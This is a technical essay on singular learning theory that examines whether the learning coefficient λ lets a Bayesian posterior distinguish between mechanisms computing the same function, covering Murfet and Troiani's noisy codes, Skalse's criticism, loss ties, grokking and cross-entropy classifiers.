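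Murfet and Troiani also compute the Hessian and find curvature in "only four out of thirty" directions. They call this remarkable, but the rank could not exceed six for any program, because there are only six inputs and each influence function is a list of six numbers. Two of the flat directions combine sensitive errors. One of them raises the probability that the machine stays put on a B when it should move right, and lowers the probability that it misreads "accept" as "reject" in the row for (A, reject). The second probability is already zero at the exact program, so it cannot go lower. Murfet and Troiani note that both directions lead out of the space of noisy codes. The directions show that the two kinds of error have related effects, but they don't lower λ.

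For detectA(1), the paper examines a single direction, in which the only error allowed is a new state of "reject" in place of "accept" in the row for (A, reject). In both machines, a single such error makes the answer wrong only for BA, and can do so in only one way, so both have H ≈ w²/6 and λ = 1/2 in that direction. Murfet and Troiani conclude that the differences between the two machines are irrelevant to errors in this entry.

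The seven entries that matter for the two-step task are the same in both machines' tables. We can therefore change the other eleven gradually from one machine's values to the other's, passing through noisy codes, without producing a wrong answer. The machines lie on the same flat piece of exact solutions, and counting harmful combinations for detectA(1) again gives λ = 4. For so short a task, the learning coefficient doesn't favour either machine, and the weight of each depends on where we draw the boundary between them. Longer strings and more steps would use more of the entries and might separate the machines, but the paper doesn't calculate this.

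### From upper bounds to a ranking

Murfet and Troiani conclude that the posterior can distinguish between implementations. This follows from the free energy formula if some pair of exact programs for the same function has different values of λ.

The paper doesn't give an example of such a pair. Its result on error correction is an upper bound, its result on control flow concerns the Hessian, and its only side-by-side comparison finds equal values in the direction it examines. Upper bounds can't rank two programs, because the true values may be far lower and in the opposite order.

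A code with three entries shows this. Suppose each entry should hold the same bit, and let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the probabilities of misreading them. Three programs could use the code as follows, with the voting procedure itself free of errors:

| Program | Probability of a wrong answer, roughly | Upper bound on λ | Actual λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the first entry once | w₁ | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Reads all three entries and votes | w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
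| Reads the first entry three times and votes | 3w₁² | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The bounds come from the formula with d = 3, where r = 0 for the first program and r = 1 for the others. The bound is exact for the program that votes across three entries. If every pair of error probabilities has a product below δ, the product of all three is below δ^(3/2), and the volume of such parameters shrinks as δ^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors. Setting δ = √ε gives λ = 3/4.

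The program with a single reading has a smaller λ than the program that votes across three entries, because it leaves two entries idle and idle entries add nothing to λ. Ranking the programs by their bounds would wrongly put it last. The two voting programs have the same bound, but their true λs differ by a factor of three.

Unlike the paper, the table also shows that all three programs compute the same function but have different values of λ, so a posterior over noisy codes can weight implementations unequally. The values assume one way of reading the code and could differ on another universal machine.

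The stronger part of structural Bayesianism, that the posterior concentrates on programs that work "properly", doesn't follow. The program that votes across three entries still works after any single error, whereas the first program fails if its one reading is wrong. Most engineers would call the voting program better built, yet the odds favoring the first program over it grow as n^(1/4). Error correction lowers λ relative to a program that needs the same entries and doesn't correct errors in them, but not necessarily relative to one that needs fewer entries.

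Murfet and Troiani present the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis. In it, changing one weight slightly is a local change to the network's algorithm, like a small chance of misreading one entry of a table. Directions in which the outputs stay the same then indicate parts that don't matter or parts that can compensate for one another. The corner rules out such compensation for noisy codes, but weights can be negative as well as positive, so compensation can lower λ in a network. However, a network's weights aren't given as a list of instructions, and the theorem about syndromes doesn't cover them.

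### Short programs and degenerate programs

People often describe the Bayesian preference for simplicity as a preference for short programs, and the learning coefficient λ is partly consistent with this. If every code has the same number of entries, a shorter program leaves more of them unused. Each error type adds nothing to λ in an unused entry, but can add up to 1/2 in a used one. Murfet and Troiani therefore expect some relation between λ and program length for many ways of adding noise.

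A longer program can still have a smaller λ. A program that reads one entry three times uses no more of that stored data than a program that reads it once, and its λ is half as large, but it takes longer to run. A real voting routine would also need instructions of its own, which can go wrong. Suppose the routine adds k error types that can each spoil the answer alone, and that it protects N bits, each with one possible wrong value. The added instructions raise λ by k/2 and the protection lowers it by N/4, so the routine reduces λ overall only if N is more than 2k. With 20 such error types, it would have to protect more than 40 bits. If the routine does reduce λ, the posterior eventually favours the longer program.

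Troiani and Murfet relate the two kinds of simplicity through Solomonoff's distribution, a standard formal version of the preference for short programs. The probability of a string is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that output it, so a program one bit longer counts half as much.

For any statistical model that meets certain computability conditions, one can construct a program that acts as a sampler. It draws a parameter from the prior by repeatedly dividing the parameter space into smaller boxes and choosing one at random, and it outputs simulated observations as it goes. Before the t-th observation, it narrows the box until the logarithm of that observation's probability is accurate to within 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, however long the program runs. The negative logarithm of the probability that the sampler outputs a given dataset is therefore within π²/6 of the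 free energy of the whole parameter space.

Since the sampler is one of the programs in Solomonoff's sum, the probability M of the data satisfies

−log M ≤ nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

Here λ and m belong to the whole model, not to one solution in it. The sampler's length times log 2 is part of the bounded remainder. The penalty for a longer description is therefore fixed, whereas the penalty for a larger λ grows with the amount of data.

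The inequality for M is again only an upper bound, but each sampler's contribution to the sum follows the free energy formula up to a bounded remainder, so we can compare two samplers. If one is 100 bits longer but its model's λ is lower by 5, the two contributions match at n = 2²⁰, about a million samples, all else being equal.

This comparison is between whole models, each with many parameters. To rank two programs within the same space of noisy codes, we still need the local λ of each. Length can affect that ranking through the prior, for example if we make the prior density around each program proportional to 2^(−length). Like any positive prior, this only multiplies the odds by a constant, but the constant can matter even at very large sample sizes. If a program is 20 bits longer than its rival and has a λ lower by 1/4, the two become equally probable only at n = 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴ samples.

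## The case that only the learned function matters

Murfet and Troiani contrast their thesis with what they call "a purely functional view of inference". On this view, a Bayesian learner chooses between functions, and parameters only represent those functions. Two mechanisms that compute the same function make the same predictions, so it makes no difference how the posterior divides its weight between them.

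### A posterior over functions

The view is easiest to state in a discrete setting, which *My impression of singular learning theory* also uses. A computer stores each weight with limited precision, so a network has finitely many parameter settings, and each setting computes one function. The rule that assigns functions to settings is the parameter-function map. Let P(f) be the total prior probability of all settings that compute f. These settings have the same loss on any dataset, which we can call L_n(f), so

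P(f | data) ∝ P(f) exp(−nL_n(f))

Suppose P(f) is 0.03, with 0.02 from settings that use mechanism A and 0.01 from settings that use B. Only the total, 0.03, affects the posterior probability of f. The odds of A over B among these settings are 2 to 1 before any data arrive, and they stay the same however much data arrives.

The odds between regions, by contrast, grow as a power of n, because a region also contains parameters that compute slightly different functions. In the regression example, where w = −1 and w = 1 both compute zero, if w could only take values 0.01 apart, the odds for the region around w = 1 would fall from about 15 to 1 at ten thousand samples to 5 to 1 at a million and 1.3 to 1 at a hundred million. They return to even because the data eventually rule out every neighbouring value and leave one exact setting on each side. With ordinary double-precision numbers this would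 take more than 10⁶⁰ samples, so in practice the neighbouring values always matter.

Someone who holds the functional view can therefore treat λ as a property of functions. By the volume law, the smallest λ among the mechanisms that compute f determines how fast the prior weight near f shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Any preference for simple functions must then come from a parameter-function map that gives them more parameter volume.

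### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse made the best-known criticism along these lines. He had earlier worked on why neural networks generalise, meaning why they predict well on new data from the same source. Singular learning theory is sometimes presented as an answer to this question. According to the summary of a talk called *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, for instance, the theory explains generalisation through degeneracy in the loss.

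In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that a low λ does not guarantee a simple function. A learner's bias towards particular functions depends on its prior and its parameter-function map, and he thinks the theory abstracts away from both. He calls the theory's result on generalisation "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because it shows only that predictions will be good relative to the learner's own prior, which is useful only if that prior suits the problems we face.

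His example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the single data point (1, 1). The constant is intuitively the simplest. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, and that the learner will therefore favour the most complex of the five.

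He is right about the preference, but it comes from the multiplicity m, not λ. Suppose one of the five functions is true and the inputs vary enough to determine every coefficient. The excess loss then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. Each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ whether its true value is 0 or 1, so the lowest λ is 5/2 for all five functions. A product of k parameters adds k − 1 to m if its true value is 0 and nothing if it is 1, which gives m = 7 for the constant and m = 11 for x⁴. If each parameter has a uniform prior between −2 and 2 and every coefficient must be correct to within 0.01, the prior weight near x⁴ is about 51 times the weight near the constant.

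Skalse also doubts results that need infinite data and an analytic loss. The loss min(|x|, |y|) has corners, and with it a small square centred where the two axes cross gets only about twice the weight of an equal square elsewhere on an axis, however large n is. With the analytic loss a²b², that ratio grows as log n. He adds that classical learning theory already explains good generalisation with unlimited data, so the open question is why networks do well with little data.

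His own explanation relies on Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. He proposes that the share of a network's parameter space that computes f is roughly 2^(−K(f)), the weight that Solomonoff's distribution gives to that program. He also assumes, based on experiments comparing SGD with a posterior over functions, that SGD roughly samples from the parameters that fit the data. Given both assumptions, he sees no further need for singular learning theory.

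### The replies

Researchers in the field conceded much of this. Murfet thought the theory came close to explaining how models with very many parameters can generalise at all, but he agreed that it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

Skalse conceded that his polynomial is artificial and that low λ almost certainly does go with simplicity in neural networks. One reply suggested that this is because simpler functions leave a ReLU network's parameters more freedom to vary without changing the function. With one input, such a network computes a function made of straight pieces joined at bends. If two neighbouring pieces lie on the same line, the bend between them is invisible and can move as far as the next bend without changing the function. This argument is specific to ReLU networks, though, and Skalse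 pointed out that one can build a parametrisation where it fails.

Another reply under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* points out a similar gap in his own account. One way to describe f is to describe the parameter-function map and then keep halving parameter space until only the part that computes f is left. K(f) therefore can't be much larger than the length of the map's description plus the number of halvings. If the map is simple, this bound means that every complex function has a small share of parameter space. The bound doesn't guarantee that simple functions have large shares, and it also holds for ordinary polynomial fitting. Something else must explain why neural networks give so many useful simple functions a large share.

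*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objects that λ depends on the prior, the parameter-function map and the data distribution, so the theory doesn't ignore them. This is correct, but it doesn't save the explanation, because Watanabe's theorems take the map as given and state what follows from the resulting λ. They don't show that the maps of neural networks give small λ to the functions we meet in practice.

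A commenter on the Occam's razor tutorial raised a related objection, that nobody had shown that points with low λ are the useful solutions or that SGD finds them. Carroll, the tutorial's author, replied that Watanabe had proved the role of singularities in Bayesian generalisation, but left the question about SGD open. Watanabe's proof concerns how quickly a Bayesian learner's predictions approach the best the model can do. It does not cover solutions that are useful in some other sense, such as on a different kind of input.

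The whole exchange is about which function a network learns. Someone could accept all of Skalse's criticism and still think it matters which of two mechanisms a network uses to compute the same function. Skalse does not deny this, and he expects the theory to help with sudden changes during training. The claim that the mechanism doesn't matter is stronger than his criticism and needs a separate test.

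### What a larger λ costs in predictions

A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over all parameters, weighted by the posterior. Watanabe showed that for large n, the expected loss of this average exceeds the minimum by about λ/n, and Foré cites this result against Skalse.

The law can be derived informally from the free energy formula. The averaged prediction gives the next data point probability exp(−F_(n+1)) / exp(−F_n), so the loss on that point is F_(n+1) − F_n. By the formula, this difference is on average about L(w₀) + λ log(n + 1) − λ log n. The two logarithms differ by about 1/n, so the expected loss exceeds L(w₀) by about λ/n. This isn't a proof, since the remainders in the two approximations might differ, but Watanabe proves the law separately. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so the excess is d/(2n), the classical value.

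The same calculation works if we restrict the posterior to the region around one solution, so we can use it to compare the excess losses of two mechanisms. Suppose n = 10⁴ and the mechanisms have λ = 20 and λ = 30. Their excess losses are about 0.002 and 0.003 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). The difference of 0.001 nats means that the second mechanism's region gives the correct outputs about 0.1% less probability on average. If the two sets of prediction errors are unrelated, this difference would reach two standard errors after roughly 40,000 test examples.

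The choice between solutions affects predictions slightly, contrary to the functional view, because the posterior average includes neighbouring parameters that compute slightly different functions. In the regression example, both exact solutions have slope zero. But at ten thousand samples, ignoring sampling noise, the posterior average of the slope is about 0.005 near w = 1 and practically zero near w = −1, because no parameter near w = 1 gives a negative slope.

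These small differences also explain why the posterior probability of one mechanism can exceed that of another. The odds between two regions start at the prior odds, and each data point multiplies them by the ratio of the probabilities that the two regions gave it in advance. A region with λ = 20 has an expected advantage of about 10/k nats over one with λ = 30 at the k-th point. Between the hundredth sample and the ten-thousandth, this adds up to 46 nats, which multiplies the odds by 10²⁰. The functional view is correct that Bayes' rule updates the odds using only predictions, but two regions around identical functions can differ in how well they predict.

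Training normally produces one set of weights instead of an average over many. For a single parameter drawn from the posterior, Murfet gives the expected loss as roughly the minimum plus (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, is half the posterior variance of the log-likelihood, summed over the data. In a regular model that can represent the true distribution, ν equals λ, so the excess loss doubles from λ/n to 2λ/n. In a singular model ν can differ from λ, so λ alone may not determine which mechanism predicts better from a single draw.

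*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that the large-n formula can be far off for networks with many parameters and requires the degeneracy to be exact. For example, the excess loss w⁴ + 0.001w² has λ = 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates near zero. But until n approaches a million, the posterior is too wide for that term to matter much, and the learner behaves as if λ were about 1/4. The figures of 0.002 and 0.003 assume that ten thousand samples are enough for the law to apply.

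### Where the choice could matter more

The λ/n law covers only inputs from the training distribution. Suppose two mechanisms agree on all of these inputs but disagree on others. The others add nothing to the loss, so they can't affect λ, and the posterior still comes to favour the mechanism with the smaller λ. The free energy formula therefore implies that λ can determine how the learner behaves on unfamiliar inputs, provided the mechanisms disagree there. It doesn't indicate which behaviour is correct or limit how much the mechanisms disagree.

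Such cases are plausible. Levine describes networks trained on part of the multiplication table of a finite group, an algebraic structure with a rule for combining its elements. Several algorithms fit the training data equally well, and the algebraic components a network uses vary with the random seed. A defender of the functional view can fairly answer that such mechanisms compute different functions, but this makes the view much weaker. Mechanisms would then be interchangeable only if they agree on every possible input, and training data seldom establish that.

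Two mechanisms that give the same output on every input can still give different outputs after further training, because gradient descent starts from the weights that implement one of them. The free energy formula doesn't describe how gradient descent changes those weights. Under exact Bayesian updating, the mechanism the posterior favoured halfway through wouldn't matter, because the final posterior depends only on the prior and the combined data.

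Watanabe's three-parameter network, with output (ab + c)x + ab²x², has two lines of exact solutions. One contains the no-input network, with a = 1 and b = c = 0, and the other contains the no-output network, with b = 1 and a = c = 0. Suppose we train both to output x², using squared error and inputs spread symmetrically around zero. To first order, small changes to the no-input network alter its output only by multiples of x, which don't help fit x² on symmetric inputs. Its gradient is therefore exactly zero, and gradient descent on the full data never moves it, although the noise in SGD's random batches could. The no-output network starts learning immediately, because raising a adds a multiple of x + x² to its output. The no-input network is on the line with the smaller λ, so a preference for low λ would here have favoured the slower learner. The two networks do learn differently, but we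 need their gradients to see it.

The effect of random damage to the weights depends more directly on λ. By the volume law, the probability that a random point near a solution has excess loss below ε shrinks as ε^λ when ε → 0, up to logarithmic factors. For small enough ε, random damage is therefore more likely to keep the excess loss below ε around the solution with the smaller λ.

The average harm from random weight changes depends on how steeply the loss curves, so predicting it from λ requires an extra assumption about curvature. In this example, the excess loss is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. If we add independent random changes with a small variance s² to all three weights, the average excess loss is about 2s² for the no-input network and 3s² for the no-output network. If a is 2 instead of 1 in the no-input network, its average rises to 5s² and the order reverses, although λ is still 3/4.

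The effect of a deliberate edit depends even more on the mechanism. Changing a has no effect on the no-input network, because its hidden unit outputs zero, but it changes the output of the other network. Changing b affects only the no-input network. The two networks' outputs are identical and λ is a single number for the whole neighbourhood, so an engineer can't use either to find out which weight is safe to edit.

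## When two solutions really have equal loss

The odds formula leaves out the loss on the assumption that the two solutions have the same empirical loss on every dataset. "Equal loss" often means something weaker, such as two networks with the same training error or two functions with the same average error. In those cases the loss terms don't cancel, and the prediction about λ can fail.

### Four situations

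Let A and B be the two solutions, and compare the log-probabilities they give to a single observation:

D(x, y) = log p(y | x, w_A) − log p(y | x, w_B)

The population losses are equal if D is zero on average. The empirical losses are equal on every dataset only if D is zero for every observation that can occur, since any such observation is by itself a dataset of size one. This separates four situations:

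| Situation | Population losses | Empirical losses |
|---|---|---|
| A and B compute the same function on every possible input | equal | equal on every dataset |
| A and B agree on all inputs the data distribution produces and differ elsewhere | equal | equal on every dataset |
| A and B are different functions with the same average loss | equal | different on most datasets |
| A and B both fit the present sample, but one does worse on new data | different | equal on this dataset |

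Murfet and Troiani's Turing machines take inputs from a finite set of strings, so two machines can be correct on all of these strings and disagree on longer ones. The two ways of classifying brackets in an experiment discussed later also agree on the data and differ elsewhere.

A solution that reproduces the true distribution exactly has a lower loss than any solution that gives different probabilities on the data. Two solutions that give different probabilities can therefore have equal loss only if neither is exact.

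When two solutions agree on all the data, λ determines which has the lower free energy as n grows. Similar results exist for choosing between separate models. In *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC*, Findley considers pairs of models whose log-likelihood ratio stays bounded. The probability that the Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty is (d/2) log n, selects the model with fewer parameters then tends to one. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) replaces d/2 with a penalty based on λ and proves that the criterion selects the smallest model that contains the truth.

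Watanabe's formula must also hold around each solution, so agreement on the data isn't quite enough. *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) gives an example in which the formula fails even though there is only one best function. The data are points in the plane, normally distributed around the origin. The model is the same distribution with its centre moved to (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The squared distance from this centre to the origin is 1 + a⁴, so for small a the centre moves almost along a circle, and the expected loss rises by only a⁴/2.

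The mean of a finite sample is never exactly at the origin, and the centre can move along the near-circle towards that mean. If the sample mean is one standard error off to the side, this move lowers n times the empirical loss by about 0.6 n^(1/3). At a million samples that is 60 nats, whereas λ log n, with λ = 1/4, is only 3.5. If two solutions computed the same function but only one had neighbours like these, the n^(1/3) term would outweigh any difference in λ. Such cases arise only in singular models that can't represent the true distribution.

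### Different functions with the same average loss

Nagayasu and Watanabe's *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) analyzes how the free energy behaves when the best parameters give different distributions. The formula's variance condition requires the mean of the squared log-likelihood ratio to be at most a constant times the mean of the ratio. A tie breaks this condition because the log-likelihood ratio between two tied functions, D, has mean zero, while D² has a positive mean.

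They get round this by dividing a bounded parameter space into regions, one for each best function. They assume that the variance condition holds within each region, so the usual formula gives each region's free energy. The terms nL_n no longer agree, because each function's empirical loss is a sample average with its own fluctuations. These make the terms differ by an amount of order √n, and any difference in λ log n is eventually much smaller. The function that happens to fit the sample best therefore takes almost all the posterior weight. Averaged over datasets, the free energy of the whole space is

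E[F_n] = nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1)

The number μ is the expected maximum of correlated Gaussian variables with mean zero, one for each best function. For two functions it equals s/√(2π), where s is the standard deviation of D. The coefficient λ̂ is the average of the functions' learning coefficients, weighted by how often each function fits best, and m̂ is the same average of their multiplicities. With two functions, each fits best in about half of large samples, so if their learning coefficients are 20 and 25, λ̂ is 22.5. The ordinary formula would use the smaller value, 20.

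The sample determines which function wins, but several mechanisms may compute that function. λ matters only among these mechanisms. They have the same empirical loss on every sample, so the one with the smallest λ sets the penalty.

If the expected loss of the Bayesian prediction has an expansion of this kind, it is L(w₀) − μ/(2√n), which is slightly lower than the loss of either function. The improvement comes from occasional samples on which the two functions are nearly tied. For these samples, the posterior averages the two functions' predictions, and the average predicts better than either function alone.

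#### The trapezoid example

In Nagayasu and Watanabe's example, the input x is uniform between −2 and 2. The true function is a symmetric trapezoid that rises from 0 to 1 between x = −2 and x = −1, stays at 1 until x = 1, and falls back to 0 at x = 2. The model is a single sigmoid unit with output 1/(1 + e^(−(ax + b))). A sigmoid either rises or falls, so it can follow only one slope of the trapezoid. The two best fits are a = 5.13 with b = 7.71, which follows the left slope, and its mirror image, a = −5.13 with b = 7.71.

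For the numerical check, they added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the outputs. They compared the average free energy with the formula at n = 100, 200, ..., 600, using at least 10,000 simulations at each n. The difference stayed about the same as n grew, as expected if the remainder is bounded.

In this test, the paper's set-up gives an s of about 4.4, so μ is about 1.8. At n = 600 the √n term is therefore about −43, much larger in size than λ log n, which is 6.4. The paper prints a prior for a that runs from 0 to 20, which would exclude the mirror-image optimum. This is presumably a misprint, because with only one optimum there would be no √n term to match.

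Both optima are regular minima in a model with two parameters, so both have λ = 1. The experiment therefore confirms the √n term but can't show what happens when functions with equal loss have different learning coefficients. The two losses are equal because replacing a with −a swaps the optima and leaves the loss function unchanged. Functions that tie because of such a symmetry always have the same λ, so a tie between functions with different λ has to be a coincidence.

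The tie also depends on how limited the model is. Averaging the two functions gives a lower loss than either one, so they are the best fits only because a single sigmoid unit can't represent their average. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives a similar example with two coins, whose probabilities of heads are 0.2 and 0.8. Their tie for best fit disappears when the model includes all the probabilities in between. A large network may be able to represent such averages, so this kind of tie is more likely between its local minima than between its best solutions overall.

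#### Unequal learning coefficients

In *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2020) prove that when two models have the same expected loss but make different predictions, the posterior probability of the first is close to 1 in half of all large datasets and close to 0 in the other half. Their extension to regular models with free parameters allows the numbers of parameters, d₁ and d₂, to differ, and therefore covers unequal λ. The log odds then include the term ½(d₂ − d₁) log n, the difference in λ times log n, but this term does not change the even split in the limit.

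One proposed remedy is bagging, which averages the posterior over many datasets resampled from the original. If the original has n data points and each resample has far fewer than n but far more than √n, the average posterior probability of each model tends to 1/2. Averaging removes the false confidence but does not restore the preference for the smaller model.

Their theorem compares separate models, but the same arithmetic applies to two regions of one model. The argument needs only a log n penalty and a fluctuation of order √n, so it should also work for singular solutions if Watanabe's formula holds within each region.

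### How the preference fades

Suppose A has the smaller learning coefficient, and let Δλ be the gap. If the two functions tie in population loss but differ on the data, the log odds for A are approximately

Δλ log n + s√n · z

where z is approximately a standard normal variable that depends on the sample. B wins if z is below −Δλ log n / (s√n). This threshold moves towards zero as n grows, because √n grows faster than log n.

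Take a gap of 5 and let s be 0.1. In a regression with noise of standard deviation 1, this means that the two functions typically differ by about 0.1, provided their errors are small compared with the noise. The results are very different from those for two solutions that agree exactly on the data:

| n | Probability that the solution with larger λ wins | Factor favouring smaller λ under exact equality |
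|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | about 2 in a million | 10²⁰ |
| 10⁶ | about 1 in 4 | 10³⁰ |
| 10⁸ | 0.46 | 10⁴⁰ |

At ten thousand samples, A almost always wins. At a hundred million, λ hardly affects which function wins, although the posterior is nearly always confident in one of them. The two terms are equally large at about 420,000 samples. If s were 0.01, they would be equal at about 80 million, so λ can matter even with many samples if the functions are similar enough.

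*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) gives a simple example of this false confidence. Someone tosses a fair coin and compares two wrong hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. The posterior probability of the first hypothesis lies between 1% and 99% in 27% of samples after a thousand tosses, but in only 0.9% of samples after a million. Yang and Zhu conclude that the extreme behaviour depends on whether the two tied models make different predictions, not on whether they have free parameters.

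We can check this by giving the two hypotheses different learning coefficients. The probability of heads is 0.4 − u⁴ under the first and 0.6 + v² under the second, with equal flat priors on u and v. The best fits are still 0.4 and 0.6, but now λ = 1/4 for the first and λ = 1/2 for the second. If n tosses give equal numbers of heads and tails, the odds in favor of the first are about 0.82 n^(1/4), or 26 to 1 for a million tosses.

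Each head above half a million divides these odds by 2.25, so five are enough to reverse them. The number of heads typically differs from half a million by about 500, so the hypothesis with the larger λ wins in 49.6% of samples at a million tosses, compared with 48% at ten thousand.

A penalty must grow faster than √n to reliably select the simpler of two different functions with equal loss. Bayes' rule supplies only a penalty proportional to log n. *On model selection criteria for climate change impact studies* (2018) reports that a penalty of this size is too small, but that one proportional to √(n log n) is large enough. At a million samples, log n is 13.8 and √(n log n) is about 3,700.

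### How close the losses must be

Trained networks seldom have exactly equal loss, so we need to know how large a difference λ can outweigh. Suppose A has the smaller λ, but its population loss is higher by δ. The loss gap contributes −nδ to the log odds, and the gap in λ contributes Δλ log n. For λ to decide, δ must be well below

Δλ · log n / n

For a gap of 1 in λ, this tolerance is about 9 × 10⁻⁴ nats at ten thousand samples, 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ at a million and 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ at a hundred million. Two losses that agree to three decimal places can still differ by 0.0005. At a million samples, that difference contributes 500 nats to the log odds, while the gap in λ contributes 14.

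If the two solutions give different outputs on the data, s√n must also be well below Δλ log n. At a million samples and a gap of 1 in λ, s must be well below 0.014. This condition needs no separate check if one of the solutions reproduces the true distribution, because s is then about √(2δ) when δ is small. With δ at a tenth of the tolerance, s√n is about 1.7 nats, while the gap in λ still contributes 14 nats.

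The tolerance is hard to check by experiment. If s is 0.1, measuring a loss difference with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ takes about 50 million test examples. A proof that the two solutions give the same probabilities is therefore more convincing evidence of equal loss than a measurement.

Even when the loss gap is above the tolerance, the worse function can get most of the posterior. Yang and Zhu also compare 0.42 with 0.6 for the fair coin. The first is closer to the truth, and its loss is about 0.007 lower. Yet at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses, the worse hypothesis gets more than 99% of the posterior in over 1% of samples. When two functions give different outputs, the loss gap outweighs the noise only once n is well above (s/δ)², which here is about 2,400.

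### Solutions that tie only on the training sample

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to predict new ones correctly. Its training loss can be nearly the same before and after this change, so a difference in λ might explain the change.

Watanabe's formula doesn't apply directly to this comparison, because it describes a region around a minimum of the population loss. The memorising solution isn't such a minimum, since its weights depend on which examples were in the sample. At the current n, the posterior weight around the memorising solution depends on the volume of nearby parameters that fit this particular sample, which λ doesn't measure. As new data arrive, the memorising solution's empirical loss rises and the two solutions no longer have equal loss.

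Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking*, applies the formula to networks that add two numbers modulo 53. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks, each on 40% of the 2,809 possible sums, and 168 of them grokked. Lakkapragada then estimated λ before and after grokking, computed the change in free energy and tested whether it predicts how long grokking takes. The relation was weak, and a second test on a different kind of network was inconclusive. The paper's version of the formula requires each point to minimise the population loss, but a memorising network doesn't minimise it.

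In this task the difference in population loss is much larger than any plausible effect of λ. Suppose the memorising network gives equal probability to all 53 answers on sums it has never seen. Its loss on each new sum is then log 53, or about 4 nats, higher than that of a network that adds correctly. Ten new sums would multiply the odds for the correct network by about 10¹⁷.

Lakkapragada also reports, without full results, a sine-wave regression in which a wide memorising network had a smaller estimated λ than a model that generalised. The two had different architectures, so they don't compete in the same posterior, but the example suggests that the solution which generalises doesn't always have the smaller λ.

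Someone could instead define the data distribution as random draws from the roughly 1,120 training sums. The memorising and correct networks could then agree on every input that occurs, and the posterior would favour the one with the lower λ as n grew. But n would count repeated draws of the same sums, and λ would describe a loss that excludes the other 60% of the table. This result would not describe the posterior of a learner who has seen each training sum once.

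### Classifiers whose loss has no minimum

Cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the labels contain no errors, a perfect classifier would give every correct label probability 1. A standard network turns its outputs into probabilities with a function that never reaches 1, so its loss is always above zero. Once the network classifies everything correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its outputs larger. The loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without bound, so there is no minimum w₀ at which to define λ.

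Consider a classifier with one weight w, which gives the correct label probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), or about e^(−w) when w is large. The loss is below a small ε whenever w exceeds about log(1/ε). This interval has infinite length, so the volume law has no exponent.

A prior makes the weight of this interval finite, but it also determines the exponent. If the prior density falls off as e^(−rw), the interval's weight is proportional to ε^r, as if λ were r. With a standard Gaussian prior, the weight shrinks faster than any power of ε, and the free energy grows roughly as (log n)²/2 instead of a multiple of log n.

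Two classifiers can also have different losses even if both always choose the right label. If one gives the correct label log-odds of 10 and the other 11, their losses are about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. At a million samples, this difference contributes about 29 nats to the log odds between them, about twice what a gap of 1 in λ contributes. For the odds formula, two classifiers agree on the data only if they give the same probabilities.

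One remedy is to bound the weights. If w can be at most 20, the loss has a minimum at w = 20, and the formula applies with λ = 1 because the loss rises linearly as w decreases from 20. But the slope there is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so somewhat smaller values of w fit the data about as well as w = 20 until n is well above 5 × 10⁸.

The other common remedy is to penalise large weights, as weight decay does in training. This also creates a minimum, but the minimum loss can differ between mechanisms. Suppose the penalty is 10⁻⁴ times half the sum of the squared weights, and one mechanism needs twice as large a sum as another to reach the same log-odds. Their lowest total losses are then about 0.0057 and 0.0033. If the penalty applies to every sample, this difference contributes about 2,400 nats at a million samples, while a gap of 5 in λ contributes 69.

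The noisy codes of Murfet and Troiani avoid this difficulty because an exact program is a point in a bounded parameter space. Label errors can have a similar effect in an ordinary classifier. If a random 1% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, the best log-odds are log 99, or about 4.6. Any mechanism that can produce exactly these log-odds on every input then reaches the minimum with finite weights, and two such mechanisms have the same loss on every dataset.

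## What a difference in learning coefficient reveals about a mechanism

If two solutions give the same probabilities on all the data but have different learning coefficients, the loss must have a different local shape at each. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) makes the general point that the excess loss is zero at every exact solution but can rise differently around each.

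Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates preserve λ, so if two solutions have different λ, no such change can turn the loss around one into the loss around the other. The solutions therefore can't be copies of each other under a symmetry of the network, such as swapping two hidden units.

Small examples show that two solutions can have different values of λ but the same mechanism, or equal values but different mechanisms.

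### One mechanism with two learning coefficients

Consider a network that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and should output 2x. Its output is

wx + a·ReLU(x − t)

A direct link multiplies x by w, and a hidden unit with output weight a switches on when x exceeds t. If w = 2, the direct link gives the right answer and the hidden unit must add nothing. One solution has t = 2 and a = 1, so the unit never switches on. Another has t = 1/2 and a = 0, so the unit switches on for half the range of inputs but adds nothing to the output.

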